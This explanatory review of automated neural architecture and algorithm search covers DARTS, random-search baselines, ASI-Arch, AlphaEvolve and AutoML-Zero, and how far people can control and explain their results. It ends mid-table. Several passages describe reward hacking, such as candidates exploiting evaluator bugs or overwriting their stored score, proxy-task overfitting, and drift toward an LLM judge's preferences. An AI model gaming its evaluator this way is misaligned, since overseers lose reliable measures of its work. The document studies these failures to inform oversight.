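# How Well People Understand and Control Automated Searches for AI Architectures and Algorithms

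## What is automated architecture and algorithm search, and where do people control it?

Automated architecture and algorithm search uses computer programs to design parts of machine learning systems that people would otherwise design by hand. Some searches design a neural network's architecture, meaning its layers and the connections between them. Others design an update rule, the formula that turns gradients (the slopes of the error with respect to each weight) into changes to the weights, or a whole program. In every case, a computer generates many designs, tests them and builds on those that score well.

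The best-known branch, neural architecture search, goes back to at least the late 1980s. It drew little attention until 2016, when Zoph and Le reported a search that ran for two weeks on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). By the time White, Safari and colleagues surveyed the field in *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), more than 1,000 papers on it had come out in about two years.

### The search loop

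These searches look for very different things, but nearly all of them run the same loop. A proposer makes new candidates, each of which is one architecture, rule or program. The search space is the set of all candidates it can propose. An evaluator, usually ordinary code, runs and scores each candidate. A selection step then chooses which candidates to build on in the next round.

An early survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), divides the process slightly differently, into search space, search strategy and performance estimation. Its "search strategy" covers both proposing and selecting candidates. Separating the two is useful when discussing human control, because people can change which candidates are kept without changing how they are proposed.

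For architectures, White and colleagues write the goal as one problem nested inside another:

min over a in A of L_val(w\*(a), a), where w\*(a) = argmin over w of L_train(w, a)

Here A is the search space and a is one architecture in it. Ordinary training finds w\*(a), the weights that give that architecture its lowest loss (error) on the training data. The search then looks for the architecture whose trained network has the lowest loss on validation data, which training did not use. The search takes a lot of computation because the inner problem is a complete training run, and the outer problem needs one for every candidate.

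### A worked example

Suppose a search is looking for an update rule that moves a single weight w to 0, the minimum of w². The gradient g is 2w. The search space contains rules that subtract either c × g or c × sign(g) from w, where c is a positive constant and sign(g) is +1 when g is positive and −1 when it is negative. The evaluator starts w at 1, applies the rule twice and reports the final value of w², so a lower score is better. In the first round, the proposer draws three rules at random.

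| Round | Rule | Path of w | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: subtract 0.1 × g | 1 → 0.8 → 0.64 | 0.41 | drops out |
| 1 | B: subtract 0.3 × sign(g) | 1 → 0.7 → 0.4 | 0.16 | survives as parent |
| 1 | C: subtract 1 × g | 1 → −1 → 1 | 1.00 | drops out |
| 2 | D: subtract 0.5 × sign(g) | 1 → 0.5 → 0 | 0 | wins |
| 2 | E: subtract 0.3 × g | 1 → 0.4 → 0.16 | 0.03 | runner-up |

Rule B has the best score in the first round, so the selection step keeps it. The proposer copies B twice and makes one random change, a mutation, to each copy. One copy gets a new constant and becomes D, and the other loses its sign operation and becomes E. D scores a perfect 0, and the search returns it.

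D is nevertheless the worse rule. Its steps always have length 0.5, and two of them happen to cover the distance from 1 to 0. If w starts at 10 and each rule takes ten steps, D only reaches 5, for a score of 25, while E reaches about 0.001, for a score of about one millionth. The loop worked as designed, but the task it used for scoring was too small to rank the two rules correctly.

### Kinds of proposer

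Random sampling draws each candidate independently. In reinforcement learning, a second network called a controller builds candidates piece by piece, and their scores serve as rewards that train it. Evolution keeps a population of candidates and mutates the better ones, as in the example. Gradient descent needs a relaxed search space. DARTS, for instance, replaces each either/or choice with a weighted mixture of operations, adjusts the weights smoothly, and at the end keeps only the operation with the largest weight in each place. The newest proposers are language models that edit code. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) prompts the model with earlier programs and their scores and applies the edit that it returns. When every candidate is a piece of code, the search is a program search, whichever proposer it uses.

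How much the proposer matters depends on the search space. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random sampling five times each on the same space with the same training code. Evolution found accurate networks sooner than reinforcement learning, but the two ended at similar accuracy, and both did better than random sampling. White and colleagues note that random sampling does surprisingly well when people have already filled the space with strong designs. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) shows how badly it does when good candidates are rare. The best of more than two million random programs was still clearly worse than AdamW, a standard hand-designed optimizer.

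A language model also restricts the search to programs that fit what it has learned about plausible algorithms (*Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery*, 2026), even if the search space formally includes every program in a given programming language. Part of the search's boundary therefore lies in the model's weights, where nobody can read it directly.

### Proxy tasks

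Real and colleagues trained 20,000 small networks for 25 passes over the data each and scored them, which took 450 GPUs about seven days. They then enlarged the best 20 and trained those for 600 passes. Training all 20,000 for 600 passes would have taken the same GPUs 24 times as long, or more than five months, and enlarging them all first would have taken longer still.

Searches therefore score candidates on a proxy task, which stands in for the task that matters but uses a smaller model, less data or shorter training. Li and Talwalkar (2018), in *What is neural architecture search?*, estimate that partial training takes roughly a tenth of the compute of full training. Methods that reuse weights across candidates take a hundredth to a thousandth. All of these savings depend on candidates ranking in about the same order on the quick test as on the full one. For methods that reuse weights,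 White and colleagues found published evidence for and against this assumption, and no good way to tell in advance whether it will hold in a particular case.

Chen and colleagues measured how a proxy failed in their search for optimizers. The search scored each candidate on a proxy task that ran for at most 20 minutes on one chip, while the training jobs they cared about could be more than 10,000 times larger. They also tested the search's best programs on a task about 500 times larger than the proxy. At some point in a run, results on the larger task began to get worse while the proxy score kept improving. They call this meta-overfitting, and Rule D is a small example of it. It began about 15% of the way through one run and about 90% of the way through another, and the runs where it began later tended to yield better optimizers.

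### Exploits

An exploit, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, is a candidate that scores well by using a flaw in the evaluator or its surroundings, without doing what people wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare it to a student who copies another student's homework. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers working with simulated evolution. Two of its four categories correspond to sources of exploits: a score that does not measure what the experimenter had in mind, and a software or hardware bug that nobody knew about.

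Rule D is a borderline case under the definition. It did bring w to the minimum in the test it was given, so "overfitted" describes it better. A clear exploit would leave w unchanged and overwrite the stored score with 0. The example's search space contains no such candidate because it holds only two kinds of formula. A space of arbitrary code gives a search more freedom to find something new, but it also contains this exploit and many others that are harder to foresee.

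### Where people have control

People have the most control before the search starts, when they choose the search space. Li and Talwalkar argued that architecture search was not fully automated because its search spaces started from human designs. In the space that Real and colleagues used, people fixed the overall stack of the network and left only two repeating modules open, although that still leaves about 10³⁵ possible architectures. According to White and colleagues, a small space full of hand-picked choices makes good results easy to find but truly novel ones unlikely. In program searches, people similarly mark the blocks of code that the system may edit. In *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026), where a language model tunes the training of another model, the experimenters locked two settings so that the search could not change the size of the network, and left the other settings open.

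People state what they want through the evaluator. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* describes a commercial service that supplies the language models and the store of candidate programs but makes the customer responsible for the evaluator. A mathematical application of AlphaEvolve, *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), concludes that correctness is inseparable from how people specify the scoring function. Locking the evaluator so that candidates cannot edit it is not enough to prevent exploits. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied mathematicians who used a system with this lock and found that exploits were still a frequent failure. For example, some candidates returned an unexpected data type that caused the evaluation function to give them a high score.

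A third point of control is the choice of what to keep. The search loop usually applies a fixed rule. In *Bilevel Autoresearch*, a change is kept only if it lowers the validation loss. People can then apply stricter tests to the candidates that pass. Chen and colleagues tested promising optimizers on a task ten times larger than the proxy, and tested only those that beat the baseline there on a task a hundred times larger. Afterwards they removed code statements that made little or no difference, rearranged the rest by hand and gave the variables clear names.

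Finally, people can stop a run. The 11 mathematicians in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues created more than 2,300 experiments in three months. They often launched a short exploratory run, watched how it developed and restarted a corrected version. They judged runs mostly by score curves and pictures of the results rather than by reading the programs, which could exceed 1,000 lines. This kind of control works only if someone checks the right evidence in time. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), people set up and launched the search but chose none of its trials, so they influenced it almost entirely through the preparation and the final review.

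### Read, explain, predict

Whether control works depends partly on how well people understand what the search returns. People can understand a candidate at three levels: they can read it, meaning they can say what it does; they can explain why it works; and they can predict where it will fail.

People can understand Rule D at all three levels. It moves w half a unit downhill at each step, it won because two half-unit steps add up to one unit, and it will fail wherever the starting distance does not match the number of steps. Real candidates are rarely this easy to understand. Lion, the optimizer that Chen and colleagues found, is a few lines long and easy to read. They explain that its sign operation adds noise, which helps the network generalize, but this is an intuition with some supporting evidence. They learned from experiments that Lion's advantage shrinks with small batches of data.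 People therefore don't have to reach the levels in order, since enough testing can show where a rule fails before anyone knows why it works. The following sections judge each case by these three levels.

### Why the record bears on oversight

Oversight means people's ability to know what an automated process is doing, judge its results, and stop or correct it. It has become a pressing concern with automated AI research, in which AI systems choose, run and interpret experiments meant to improve AI, with little human direction. Much of the discussion is about systems that do not exist yet, but architecture and algorithm search has been producing components of AI systems for a decade. Many of the results are network diagrams or pieces of code with scores attached, which anyone can inspect. Some are in everyday use. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that it had deployed algorithms from AlphaEvolve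 across its computing systems, and one of AlphaEvolve's results sped up the training of the language model underlying AlphaEvolve.

People disagree about how far this history applies to searches run by coding agents. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, March 2026) describes an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, let a coding agent work for two days on the training of a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together sped up training by 11% when Karpathy applied them to a larger model. Critics said that he had rediscovered part of AutoML, the older practice of automating machine learning, which includes architecture search. Karpathy answered that the old searches were useless by comparison, because a language model writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can use the internet.

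His answer makes a strong case about the proposer. The rest of his loop is familiar. The agent may edit one file to improve one number, each experiment runs for a fixed time, and a small model stands in for a large one. The older record is therefore good evidence about evaluators and proxy tasks, but weaker evidence about what a much more capable proposer will do with them.

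## Does architecture search find new designs or rearrange known ones?

Most of the evidence suggests that architecture search rearranges known designs. In the years after 2017, the standard searches for image-recognition networks combined good parts that people had selected. A random combination of those parts was often nearly as accurate as the one a search returned. Newer searches use language models to write code instead of choosing from a fixed set of parts, and they produce layers that nobody had written before. But most of the ideas in those layers can be traced to published papers, and the measured gains tend to shrink on tests that the search did not use.

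### From a trained controller to a mixture of operations

Zoph and Le's controller was a recurrent network that output design choices one at a time, each for a single layer, such as the height or width of its filters. The controller became more likely to repeat choices that produced networks with above-average validation accuracy, but measuring each network's accuracy required a complete training run.

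Later searches reduced this computation by looking for one small module, called a cell, and stacking copies of it into a network, and by no longer training every candidate separately. DARTS (Differentiable Architecture Search) did both, and its search space became the field's usual test bed. In *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-Based Neural Architecture Search*, Wan, Ru and colleagues (2022) looked at a year of papers on new search methods at three leading conferences and found that almost 80% reported main results in the DARTS space or a closely related one.

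A DARTS cell has two inputs, four intermediate nodes and one output, with 14 possible connections. A finished cell uses eight of them, two for each intermediate node. Each connection performs one of seven operations: a separable convolution (two sizes), a dilated convolution (two sizes), pooling (two kinds), or a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged. The search designs one cell that preserves the size of the image and another that reduces it. Together, the two cells allow about 10¹⁸ architectures.

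In the mixture that DARTS trains, a connection with input x has this output:

output(x) = sum over operations o of p_o × o(x), where p_o = exp(α_o) / sum over all operations q of exp(α_q)

The second formula is the softmax function, which turns any set of numbers α into positive weights that add up to 1. DARTS alternates between adjusting the network's ordinary weights on the training data and adjusting the α values on the validation data. This approximates the solution to the nested search problem with less computation than solving it exactly.

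At the end of the search, a fixed rule converts the mixture into a discrete cell. Each intermediate node keeps its two strongest incoming connections, and each of these keeps only the operation with the largest weight. The rule ignores the mixture's "none" operation. Suppose a connection ends the search with weights of 0.44 for a skip connection, 0.36 for a convolution and 0.20 for pooling. The rule keeps the skip connection and discards the other 56% of the mixture, which the rest of the network had adapted to. Researchers then train a larger network made of these cells from scratch.

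### Random architectures as a baseline

When a search space is full of good designs, a search deserves credit only for how much it improves on picking architectures at random. Early papers had barely checked this. ENAS, another method that needs little computing, was compared with a single random architecture, and DARTS was compared with 8 on one task and 24 on another. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested two versions of random search, using about as much computing time as DARTS. One version trained many random architectures briefly and continued only with the best quarter at each stage. It evaluated more than 300 architectures on Penn Treebank, a language task, and more than 700 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The other version trained one set of weights shared by all architectures, as DARTS does, and used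 those weights to score thousands of random ones.

| Method | CIFAR-10 error (%) | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, as published | 2.76 | 55.7 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78 | 55.9 |
| Random baseline in the DARTS paper | 3.29 | 59.4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03 | 56.4 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85 | 55.5 |

Lower is better in both columns; perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. DARTS has a small lead on images but none on text. Even these differences are unreliable. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the shared-weights search on Penn Treebank with other random seeds, perplexity rose from 55.5 to 56.5, more than most of the gaps in the table. A hand-designed language model reached 54.4, better than every searched model in their comparison.

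Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, extended the test to 8 search methods and 5 image datasets. For each pair of method and dataset, they ran the search eight times, drew eight random architectures from the method's search space and trained all sixteen in the same way. They measured relative improvement, 100 × (accuracy of searched − accuracy of random) / accuracy of random, which cancels out what people contributed through the search space and training procedure. The searched architectures did worse than the random ones in 13 of the 40 pairs. The largest gain was 2.87%, and only one method, PDARTS, did better than random on all five datasets.

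"NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard" reports results for 214 random architectures from the DARTS search space, trained on CIFAR-10. Their accuracy averaged 97.03%, ranging from 96.18% to 97.56%. Replacing the candidate operations with a deliberately poor set shifted the distribution by only 0.18 points. The training procedure mattered far more, as adding the tricks in common use at the time raised the accuracy of random architectures by over 3 points. With all of those tricks, the best of eight random architectures came within 0.25 points of the best published result.

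When candidates are this close together, random noise accounts for much of their ranking. Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures twice with different random seeds, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.48 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation). Changing the number of stacked cells moved some architectures by up to 18 places. DARTS searches with 8 cells but builds the final network with 20, so the architecture that ranks best during the search may not rank best at full size.

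Evolution still beat random sampling in the larger experiment by Real and colleagues, and DARTS beat random search with early stopping on both tasks. But the advantage was a fraction of a point, and people had mostly fixed the design in advance.

### Familiar parts in the winning cells

Wan and colleagues studied which parts of a high-performing cell most affect its accuracy. They took a public collection of more than 50,000 DARTS architectures with known accuracies, produced with the help of more than ten search methods, and examined the best 5%. They scored each operation's importance by averaging the accuracy of all cells that differ only in that operation or its wiring, then subtracting the original cell's accuracy. A score near zero means that these changes make little difference on average. They used a statistical model to estimate the accuracies of cells that had not been trained.

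Most operations had importance scores near zero. To check this with real training runs, the researchers took 30 of the top architectures and switched off operations one by one, starting with the least important. On average, they had to remove 6 of the 16 operations before accuracy fell measurably. Removing the two most important operations did as much damage as removing almost half of the least important ones. Having a separate cell for reducing image size squares the number of possible architectures, but using a copy of the other cell instead made no significant difference.

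The parts that mattered followed one pattern, a residual link, in which a skip connection carried an input of the cell past one or more separable convolutions. This pattern appeared in 98.5% of the top architectures and would appear in about half of random ones. Skip connections and separable convolutions were already standard in networks that people had designed, and Xception, from 2017, combines them.

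Wan and colleagues then turned the pattern into two rules: include the residual link, and otherwise use only separable convolutions and skip connections. They chose the rest at random. Two architectures built this way had errors of 2.27% and 2.29% on CIFAR-10. Nine architectures from published searches, trained the same way, had errors between 2.27% and 2.92%. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, one of the two had an error of 23.9%, compared with 24.0% for the best searched architecture. Editing the nine published architectures to fit the rules improved six.

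This is strong evidence that the searches had rediscovered known designs, because the explanation alone was enough to build equally good networks. The evidence comes from small cells for image classification. Wan and colleagues do not rule out good architectures of another kind, but they doubt that the DARTS space contains many.

Some features that the winning architectures shared did not improve their accuracy. In *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (2020), Shu and colleagues found that popular methods favor wide, shallow cells, in which most nodes connect directly to the cell's inputs. These cells learn quickly, so a search that judges candidates after little training favors them, even though they are not necessarily more accurate than deeper cells after full training. Someone who looked only at the winners could easily mistake this effect of brief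 training for a principle of good design.

### Why DARTS collapses into skip connections

On some tasks, DARTS returns cells made up almost entirely of skip connections. These networks perform badly because a skip connection computes nothing. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (Zela et al., 2020) showed that DARTS still lowers the validation loss of the mixture in these cases, so the search appears to succeed even though the discrete networks derived from the mixture generalize poorly.

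The two numbers diverge because they measure different networks. In the mixture, a skip connection works from the first training step, while a convolution next to it has to learn its filters first. The skip connection also gives the gradient a clear path through the network, which helps the other operations train. Both effects raise the skip connection's α value. Once the final rule removes the other operations, the skip connection can no longer help them train.

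Zela and colleagues found a measurable sign of the failure. The poor solutions sit where the validation loss curves sharply as the α values change. Even a small change there raises the loss steeply, and replacing a mixture with a single operation is a large change. They proposed stopping the search when the curvature starts to rise, or using stronger regularization (penalties and random dropout during training) to steer the search toward flatter regions. Other researchers changed the rule for choosing the final cell. DARTS-PT ignores the α values, removes each operation from the trained mixture in turn, and keeps the one whose removal does the most harm. PDARTS caps the number of skip connections in the final cell, which works but relies on human design knowledge that the search had failed to find.

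Wan and colleagues add a reason that applies to any search method. Skip connections help when they form residual links and can do harm elsewhere, so their position matters more than that of any other operation. A search with noisy scores has trouble learning which positions help.

### Language models as architecture designers

A language model can write the code of a layer directly, so nobody has to list the possible parts beforehand. ASI-Arch, first presented under the title *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, works this way. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it to search for better forms of linear attention. Ordinary attention, the core of Transformer language models, compares every token (a word or piece of a word) with all earlier ones, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Linear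 attention instead keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it with each token. The search started from DeltaNet, a layer that checks what its memory already predicts for the current token and adds only the correction.

In each round, a language model reads summaries of earlier experiments, modifies one of the ten best architectures so far, and writes both the code and a reason for the change. Another model rejects proposals that merely repeat old ones. The system trains the survivors, sends failed runs to a debugging model, and has a further model write an analysis for later rounds. Each candidate receives this score:

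fitness = ⅓ × [σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement on benchmarks) + judge]

Both improvements are relative to DeltaNet, and σ is an S-shaped function that flattens large values so that neither improvement can dominate the score. The judge is a language model that rates the design's complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty between 0 and 1. After about 900 experiments, the flattening left little to gain from the first two terms, so the judge's rating had more influence on the score. The rating kept rising until the end, which Xu and colleagues regard as evidence of more principled and refined designs. It would also rise if the designs were drifting toward whatever the judge happens to rate highly, and the curve alone is not enough to distinguish these two explanations.

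Most of the checks in ASI-Arch guard against layers that leak information from later tokens to earlier ones. A language model learns by predicting the next token, so a model with such a leak can achieve a very low loss while being useless for writing text. ASI-Arch reviews the code for leaks before training, stops runs whose loss looks abnormally low, and discards any architecture whose training loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's. For candidates that reach the second stage, it also changes later tokens and checks that the layer's internal values for earlier tokens stay the same.

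The 10% rule is crude because it would reject a real breakthrough of that size and could miss a small leak. The direct test is much stronger, but it comes only after the first stage, when a leaking design could in principle already have served as a parent for many others. The rule does not seem to have done much harm here, since the lowest first-stage loss among the architectures that Xu and colleagues list as successes was about 6% below DeltaNet's.

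The first stage covered 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters. About three-quarters of them, 1,350, beat DeltaNet and passed the filter. The team retrained about 150 of these at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art, then trained five at 1.3 billion. Scores at 20 million parameters poorly predicted how the architectures ranked at 340 million. Among the 105, the architecture that scored highest on benchmarks at 20 million beat Gated DeltaNet, DeltaNet's hand-designed successor, by 4.1 points at that size but by only 1.3 at 340 million. The architecture that scored highest at 340 million had beaten Gated DeltaNet by only 0.4 points at 20 million.

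Xu and colleagues stress that the number of state-of-the-art architectures grew almost linearly with the number of experiments, and conclude that more computing power reliably brings more breakthroughs. But any process with a steady success rate produces linear growth, including random sampling from a good search space. The growth shows that the search kept finding state-of-the-art architectures, but it is little evidence of whether later designs were better than earlier ones.

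They compared ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose program search. Using the same language model and a budget of 120 attempts, OpenEvolve produced only about ten valid designs. The best of these still improved the benchmark average by 6.2%, compared with 9.2% for the best from ASI-Arch, which had several times as many valid designs to choose from. ASI-Arch is clearly better at writing layers that run, but it is harder to tell from these figures how much better its ideas are, because the best of many designs tends to beat the best of a few.

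### Gains on tests the search did not use

The final comparison used eight accuracy benchmarks that had guided the search and six new ones. The table shows each layer's gain over DeltaNet in percentage points and includes Mamba2, a strong layer designed by people, as a reference.

| Layer | Benchmarks used in the search | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| FusionGatedFIRNet | +1.52 | +0.25 |
| PathGateFusionNet | +0.86 | −0.11 |
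| HierGateNet | +0.83 | +0.66 |
| ContentSharpRouter | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | −0.02 | +0.19 |
| Average of the five | +0.77 | +0.29 |
| Mamba2 | +0.71 | −0.13 |

Xu and colleagues take the positive average on new benchmarks as confirmation that the gains do not come from overfitting. The drop from 0.77 to 0.29 suggests that some of the gain does come from overfitting. But Mamba2, which this search never selected, drops by even more, so the new benchmarks may just be less sensitive to a better layer. They are also noisy, since one has only 120 questions and a single answer there moves the average of all six by 0.14 points.

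All the layers trained on the same amount of text, but the five finalists processed it 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 1.4 to 2 times as much memory. In the same computing time, DeltaNet could have trained on more text. The evidence that the search is repeatable comes from the same team, which ran the pipeline twice more with a different language model, producing 120 results each time. The best scores in the two runs were 2.52 and 2.43 out of 3.

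Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, made a fairer comparison by giving every candidate the same amount of computation, so layers that needed more of it trained on less text. They also rejected any candidate that took more than 1.2 times as long per training step as the baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2). Sixteen copies of a language model, each given a description of a different scientific field, took turns proposing changes. In 80 rounds they produced 63 trained candidates. The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second, simpler memory to the one in GDN2.

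The search scored candidates on text prediction, common-sense questions and retrieval, which tests whether a model can find a fact hidden in a long text. To save time, the retrieval test gave the model the first token of the correct answer and checked whether it ranked each remaining token as the most likely next one, given the correct tokens before it. By this measure, Context-First DeltaNet improved retrieval from 28.9% to 50.0%. When Liu and colleagues had the same models write out their own answers, retrieval improved from 25.8% to 29.8%.

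On one task, with texts of about 4,000 tokens, the winning new layer scored 98% in the search and 1% in the full test, while GDN2 scored 25% and 19%. The new layer was therefore 73 points ahead in the search but 18 points behind in the full test. The misleading search scores also affected which layer won. The scores that Liu and colleagues report for four layers allow a rough reconstruction of how the search weighted its three measures, and in that reconstruction retrieval accounts for about three quarters of the winner's total.

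Even so, Context-First DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters solved the 4,000-token task almost perfectly and beat GDN2 on average in every category, including retrieval from real documents, which the search had not used. The margins were modest, at 54.5% to 52.7% on common-sense questions, 67.3% to 66.9% on the hidden-fact tasks and 33.4% to 32.5% on real documents. Each layer was trained only once, so the earlier lesson about random seeds applies here too.

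### How much people had put in

ASI-Arch's developers contrast it with older searches because it had no fixed set of parts to choose from, but it was limited in other ways. Every candidate was a modified DeltaNet layer inside an unchanged network. The layer had to keep the same inputs and outputs, and its computation had to grow more slowly than the square of the text's length. People also gave the system about 100 papers on linear attention, condensed into some 150 entries. After each experiment, the system looked up the three entries that best matched the weaknesses of the result.

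Xu and colleagues had a language model trace each component of every architecture to its source. The reading list accounted for 51.7% of the ideas, lessons from earlier experiments for 38.2% and original ideas for 10.1%. Among the 105 successful architectures, the original share was only 6.6%, while lessons from experiments rose to 44.8%. These categories depend on the model's judgment, and a lesson from an experiment may itself be about a borrowed part. However, the components also suggest that the successful designs mostly rearranged known parts. They relied on long-established gates and convolutions and rarely used the more exotic mechanisms that the system tried.

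A language model can also compile the reading list. In a further run, a model chose and summarized papers written by people, and the best score was 2.55, slightly above those of the two runs with the human list. That score differed from the better of those two by less than they differed from each other, so the lists appear to be about equally useful.

Context-First DeltaNet shows how such borrowing can lead to something new. One agent took an added memory from a recent paper. A second let the network learn the reference point against which the main memory stores information. A third, whose profile covered adaptive filtering, borrowed from that field a way to normalize corrections. The next version updated the main memory before the added one, which improved text prediction but hurt the other two measures. A fourth agent reversed the order, which produced the winning design. No step was far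 from known work, but the combination had not existed before.

Liu and colleagues also ran the search without the profiles, which were documents of about 2,000 words each. The best candidate then scored 0.54 on the search's combined measure instead of 1.04, and progress stopped at round 22. They did only one run of each kind. If the result holds up over repeated runs, what people or models write into the starting instructions matters in much the same way as the search space did in DARTS.

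*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) used a language model to build the search space and an ordinary evolutionary search to explore it. The language model first proposes and tests up to 160 complete networks. It then divides the best one into up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternative modules for each. The evolutionary search looks for the best combination in at most 160 further tests. Before any evolution, the language model's own network beat the published results on 10 of 17 tasks, which ranged from heart recordings to chess positions. The full system beat them on 11.

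Evolution and random search did equally well in these slots, each winning on three of six tasks. The space mattered more than the search method. On one image task, random search reached an error of 69.1% after 1,000 attempts in an older space built from a grammar of basic operations. It reached 11.3% after 160 attempts in the language model's slots, although those slots had a well-tested network as their starting point. Over ten repetitions, the evolution step significantly improved on the language model's network in three of the six tasks and did not help in the other three. Li and Talwalkar's finding therefore seems to hold here too, with a language model supplying the well-chosen parts that people used to supply.

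### How far people can explain the winners

People can read all of these architectures. They can also explain much of the DARTS cells' performance, since two rules are enough to reproduce it. That explanation required a collection of 50,000 trained networks and came three years after DARTS appeared at a conference.

Context-First DeltaNet is easier to analyze, because its central change fits in one line. At each token, the two memories together predict a value and miss it by an error δ. The added memory takes its correction first, and the main memory then receives what is left:

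remaining error = (1 − c²β/κ) × δ

Here c² is the weight of the added memory, which starts at 1/128 and always stays below 1/8. β is the average of a set of gates and lies between 0 and 1, and κ is a normalizing factor close to 1. Given these limits, the main memory receives over 99% of the error at the start of training and never less than about 84%. The formula therefore shows how the reversed order changes the main memory's correction, but why the reversed order helps is less certain. Liu and colleagues suggest that the added memory absorbs what all queries have in common and leaves the main memory free for specifics. The formula is compatible with that idea but does not prove it, and it gives no reason to expect 98% on one version of a retrieval test and 1% on another.

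Jeong and colleagues could explain a failure by examining the search space. On a task that involves simulating fluid flow through porous material, three language models all proposed the same well-known type of network, but evolution improved the network in only one of the three search spaces. One of the other spaces offered no real alternative for the network's most important layers, so evolution had no other option to select. The successful space included a simpler version of those layers, and evolution selected it.

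The explanations in ASI-Arch come largely from the system's own analysis model, which compares related architectures that differ in a few components and infers what each component contributes. Xu and colleagues describe this as approximating an ablation study, in which researchers remove one part at a time and retrain. Wan and colleagues did retrain networks without the parts in question, so their account has firmer support.

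Xu and colleagues did run one demanding test of the system's explanations. The system summarized the 105 successful architectures as general rules about routing, gating and stability, then applied the rules to three other kinds of layer. If the rules explain why the designs work, they should help there too. The benchmark average rose by 2.05 points for GLA (the layer most similar to DeltaNet), by 0.35 for Mamba2 and by 0.14 for HGRN2. Each figure comes from a variant that the team selected for the comparison, which favors a positive result. The rules seem to capture something true about layers that resemble DeltaNet, but there is little evidence that they apply much more widely.

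## Can people explain algorithms that evolution writes as code?

People can explain much of the code that evolution writes, but only after a good deal of work. The raw programs are full of lines that do nothing, and the useful lines often express ordinary techniques in strange ways. In the two best-documented cases, AutoML-Zero and the optimizer Lion, researchers cut the programs down to their essential lines and ran experiments to test what those lines contribute. They could then say what nearly every line did and why most of them helped. To learn where the algorithms fail, they relied mainly on running them on more tasks.

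### A learning algorithm as three short functions

Architecture search designs the network, but people still decide how it learns. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Real, Liang and colleagues let evolution write the whole learning algorithm. Each candidate is a program with three functions. Setup runs once and gives variables their starting values. Predict reads one example and writes a prediction. Learn then receives the correct answer and can change anything in memory. The memory has a few slots for single numbers, vectors and matrices, which all start at zero.

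An instruction applies one operation to the contents of some slots and stores the result in another, as in s4 = s0 − s1. The team chose the 65 operations by imagining a school curriculum that stops just before calculus. The list includes arithmetic, trigonometry, vector and matrix products, averages and random numbers, but no derivatives or machine learning concepts. A program that learns by gradient descent therefore has to compute the gradient using multiplication and addition.

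The evaluator runs Predict and Learn in turn on the training examples, then runs Predict alone on the validation examples. In the main experiments, each task was to distinguish two kinds of object in CIFAR-10 photographs. Random projections reduced the 3,072 numbers that describe a photograph to between 8 and 256, so the tasks took little enough computation to serve as proxies. A program's score is its median result across several tasks.

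Evolution starts with a population of empty programs. In each cycle it draws ten at random, copies the best of them, mutates the copy and discards the oldest program in the population. A mutation inserts or deletes an instruction, changes one of an instruction's arguments, or replaces all the instructions in one function with random ones.

A single processor core could score 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second, partly because the system recognized duplicates. It trained each new program for ten steps, recorded its predictions on ten more examples along the way, and reused an earlier program's score if the predictions matched. The main experiments ran on 10,000 processes for about five days.

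### How rare good programs are

Real and colleagues measured the difficulty of their search space by sampling programs at random. On the easiest task, where the answer is a weighted sum of eight numbers, about one program in 10 million beat ordinary linear regression trained by gradient descent. On tasks almost as simple, the rate could be as low as one in a trillion. Both rates overstate how common such programs are in the full search space, because for this measurement the team allowed only the necessary operations and fixed the length of each function to match a known solution.

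Random search is a strong competitor in the spaces that architecture search uses, but it did much worse in this space of algorithms written as code. Evolution was five times as efficient on the easiest task, and its lead grew as the tasks got harder. Random search found no solution when a small neural network with random weights generated the data.

Evolution did find solutions to that problem, but the kind of solution depended on the evaluator. When the evaluator used a single task, the winning program contained the right prediction formula with the network's weights written into it as constants, which made it useless for any other task. With 100 tasks that had different weights, no set of constants could do well on all of them, so evolution produced code that learns the weights from examples. This code included backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight contributed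 to the error. People had again limited the operations to those that such a network needs, but they had not specified how to arrange them.

### The best program evolved from photographs

In the next experiments, the team allowed nearly the full list of operations and started from empty programs. In 13 of 20 runs, the best program beat a two-layer neural network on pairs of object classes that the search had not used. The team then took the best program overall, tuned its constants, and tested it on full-size images. They used as much computation to tune the two hand-designed baselines as to find and tune the evolved program. The table shows accuracy in percent.

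| Source of images | Logistic regression | Two-layer neural network | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.65 | 82.22 | 84.06 |
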